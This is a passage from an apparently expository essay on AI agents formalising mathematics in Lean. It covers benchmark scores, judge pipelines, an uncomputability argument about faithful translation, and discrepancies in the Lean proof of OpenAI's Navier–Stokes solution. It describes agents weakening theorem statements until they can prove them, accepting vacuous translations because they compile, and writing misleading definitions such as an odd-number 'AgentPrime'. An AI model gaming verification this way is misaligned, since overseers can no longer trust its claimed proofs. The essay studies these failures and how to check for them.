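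Two AI judges each compared the submitted Lean with the original formal version, and compared a prose translation of the submitted Lean with the original prose problem. An attempt counted as correct only if all four comparisons succeeded. Each system had four attempts at a problem and needed only one to be correct.

| System | Compiled | Right theorem with a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 43.2% | 18.4% |
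| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| AIProver on its own | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

Claude Code produced Lean code that compiled for 92.2% of the problems, but for more than half of those, none of its four attempts was a complete proof of the right theorem. Unfinished proofs explain little of this gap. When Jana and colleagues also accepted correct statements whose proofs contained `sorry`, Claude Code's score stayed at 41.9% and Codex's rose only to 34.6%. The agents almost always proved a theorem once they had stated it correctly. This does not quite show that stating theorems was harder than proving them, since an agent that cannot prove the right theorem may change the statement until it can prove it.

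AIProver is an open-weight model and harness that Jana and colleagues trained together. Other agents can call it for help with Lean. During training, a complete proof of the wrong theorem earned a reward of 0.30, less than the 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right one. Developers who reward a model only for proofs that Lean accepts give full reward to a complete proof of the wrong theorem.

The percentages are probably too low. If each of the four comparisons independently rejects 5% of correct attempts, only about 81% of correct attempts pass all four (0.95⁴). A language model also wrote the prose versions of the Mizar theorems, and where its prose differs from the Mizar original, even a perfect translation of the prose fails a comparison. Neither problem explains why the same model with the same judges scored 41.9% in one harness and 79.8% in another. Models newer than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6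 Sol may do better without help.

Some projects now separate writing statements from proving them. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalising research results in a day or two each. One theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. In Armstrong's method, agents first write the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean, then "freeze" them so that no agent can later weaken one to make its proof easier. Freezing also preserves any existing mistakes, so the frozen statements need careful reading.

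AI reviewers can catch some of those mistakes. In *TCSAlgBench*, six AI jurors vote on each statement, and the agent that wrote it gets up to five rounds of revision, which also gives a wrong statement several chances to be accepted. If a jury accepts 5% of wrong statements, one that stays wrong through five rounds has about a 23% chance of acceptance. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two cautious approaches. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August, adds an AI review of each statement's fidelity, though its policy states that this is not expert review. Definitions in the AI-written library Tau Ceti count as untrusted until hostile reviewers and later results have tested them.

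### Whether a machine can guarantee faithful translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no such measures can be enough, because faithful translation is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their example is a textbook passage about a polynomial p. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The argument has five steps:

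1. A faithful translator must sometimes refuse. If no such n exists, the passage is about nothing, and Lean code that compiles gives it a meaning it does not have.
2. To translate the passage correctly, the translator therefore has to determine whether n exists.
3. For polynomials with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can determine this in every case, even with access to a solution of the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops.
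4. More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to questions that are harder still, without any upper limit.
5. So no program can respond to every text with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

The third step is the main mathematical step. For a single n, a program can try all possible values of the unknowns, but if there is no solution, the search never ends. A solution of the halting problem would settle each n, because it would determine whether the search stops. But the program would still have to check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found an n without solutions, and if there is none, it would never stop. The proof that no other method works uses the theorem behind the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that polynomial equations can encode the behaviour of any computer program.

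Lean can accept a translation even when the number it describes does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues give the example p = x₁ + x₂ − n. The values x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve p = 0 for every n, so the set of n without a solution is empty and r does not exist. A Lean translation can still define n with `sInf`, Mathlib's operation for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 for the empty set. Then r is 1, the remark is true, and the file compiles, so an agent that revises its translation until Lean accepts it would stop at this version.

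The weak point of the argument is that the theorem is about a translator that must always answer. A translator that may also reply "I can't tell" could avoid every mistake of this kind. Mathlib has another operation, `Nat.find`, that requires a proof that a suitable number exists. A translator restricted to `Nat.find` could not get the passage about x₁ + x₂ − n to compile. It would also fail to translate some sound passages because it could not find the existence proofs, but it would never produce a made-up value for n. Bastounis and colleagues seem to accept that such systems are possible, since they call building a trustworthy translator an open problem and announce further work on it.

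Their result is also about the worst case. Writers of ordinary textbooks usually prove that an object exists before they use it, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often they don't. The errors people find are more mundane. The most common cause of errors in the Formal Conjectures collection was misrepresenting the source, which people can avoid without solving an unsolvable problem.

Human translators face the same limit, so the theorem is no reason to prefer them to machines. No mathematician has a method that decides, for every polynomial, whether n exists, and neither did the imagined author of the textbook. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible text, which referees have never provided either.

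The paper's practical evidence is more worrying than its theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, after using other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote two Lean users who read some of the code. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved what Mathlib already contained and failed on everything else. Both read only parts of the library, but they quickly found errors that the AI reviewers had missed.

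### The Navier–Stokes proof and the paper beside it

Bastounis and colleagues also distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, the agent starts with a fixed, correct formal statement and uses a written proof as a guide to proving it in Lean. In the second, the agent translates the whole text into Lean, including its argument. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

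In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The wrong proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof did not confirm the original argument.

They claim the same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which consists of a long paper and a Lean proof. They found two places where the paper and the proof differ, first with help from GPT-6 Astra and then by comparing the texts themselves.

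The first is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which bounds m derivatives of a function's image under the inverse of a certain operator. The estimate requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the original function F in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean version. F depends on two periodic variables, so it splits into waves with frequencies k, where k is a pair of whole numbers. Taking m derivatives multiplies the size of each wave by up to |k|ᵐ, and inverting the operator can multiply it by another factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both steps they still shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of a given size grows like |k|, so together they contribute about 1/|k|², and the sum over all sizes is finite. The same argument works with m + 5 derivatives, so both estimates are correct, but the Lean one is weaker because it assumes more. The functions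 in the Lean version have derivatives of every order, so the extra requirement does not weaken the final theorem.

The second difference is in equation (10.19), which bounds a pressure term. The paper's bound depends on the size of a velocity field near a ball of radius R, and the Lean bound also depends on how fast that field varies. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a simpler version that follows easily from Fourier analysis. An agent that has to prove every step from Mathlib has a good reason to use the simpler version.

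Bastounis and colleagues call these mistranslations and conclude that the Lean code provides no guarantee for the paper. They are right about the written argument, though they don't claim that it is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI describes its repository's contents as formalisations of the papers' results, which doesn't imply that the Lean proof follows the paper step by step. Avigad and colleagues also see little doubt about the solution, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

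The theorem therefore holds even if the prose contains errors, but the paper still needs referees. Mathematicians read proofs mainly for methods they can use elsewhere, and a wrong lemma in a paper that people believe Lean has checked could mislead them for years. Bastounis and colleagues add that future AI models will learn from the same literature. One could instead start from the Lean code and translate it into prose. Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, describes OpenAI's solution as originally written in Lean. Someone would still have to check that the translation matches the code.

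This defence also depends on having a trusted final statement. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had one, and so did the Navier–Stokes proof, because its statement was already in Formal Conjectures. The Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture did not have one.

### Restating the theorem independently

If no trusted statement exists, someone can write one after the agent finishes its proof, as Rute suggested, using only Mathlib's definitions and none of the agent's code. The agent or anyone else then derives the new statement from the agent's theorem, and Comparator checks the whole proof with the new statement as its challenge file.

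Suppose an agent claims to have proved that there are infinitely many primes, but has written its own definition:

```lean
def AgentPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ n ∧ ¬ 2 ∣ n
```

This describes the odd numbers from 3 upwards. The agent's theorem, that for every n there is a larger `AgentPrime`, is true and trivial, and its wording looks right. The independent version uses Mathlib's definition:

```lean
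theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by sorry
```

Deriving this from the agent's theorem requires showing that every `AgentPrime` is prime. The derivation fails because 9 is an `AgentPrime` but not a prime, which shows that the definition is wrong. If the agent's definition had been too strict, covering only the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, the derivation would succeed, and the agent would have proved more than necessary.

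The derivation only has to go from the agent's result to the restated theorem. Unlike in an equivalence test such as BEq+, the aim is only to prove the restated theorem, so a proof that ignores the agent's result is just as good. The agent's definitions appear only in the proof, where a mistake in them cannot make a false theorem provable.

Restating the theorem works less well as a remedy when Mathlib lacks the notions in it, because whoever restates it must also write definitions, and those need review. If two people write the definitions separately, trying to prove the two versions equivalent will expose a mistake made by only one of them, but not a misunderstanding they share. For objects like the Jacobian, the restatement can be a list of properties, but the list may have gaps like the one for curves without a point.

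Another possibility is to restate a consequence instead of the theorem. The classification of finite simple groups implies that every finite simple group can be generated by two elements. Stating this takes one line with Mathlib's definitions, whereas stating the classification in Tau Ceti depends on thousands of lines of the library's own definitions. To derive the consequence from the agent's theorem, one has to prove it for every group on the list. The derivation would fail if the agent's definition of "simple" were too strict, or if one of its definitions were loose enough to admit groups that need three generators. It would be a long project even for an agent, and it could still succeed if a definition admitted an unintended group with two generators.
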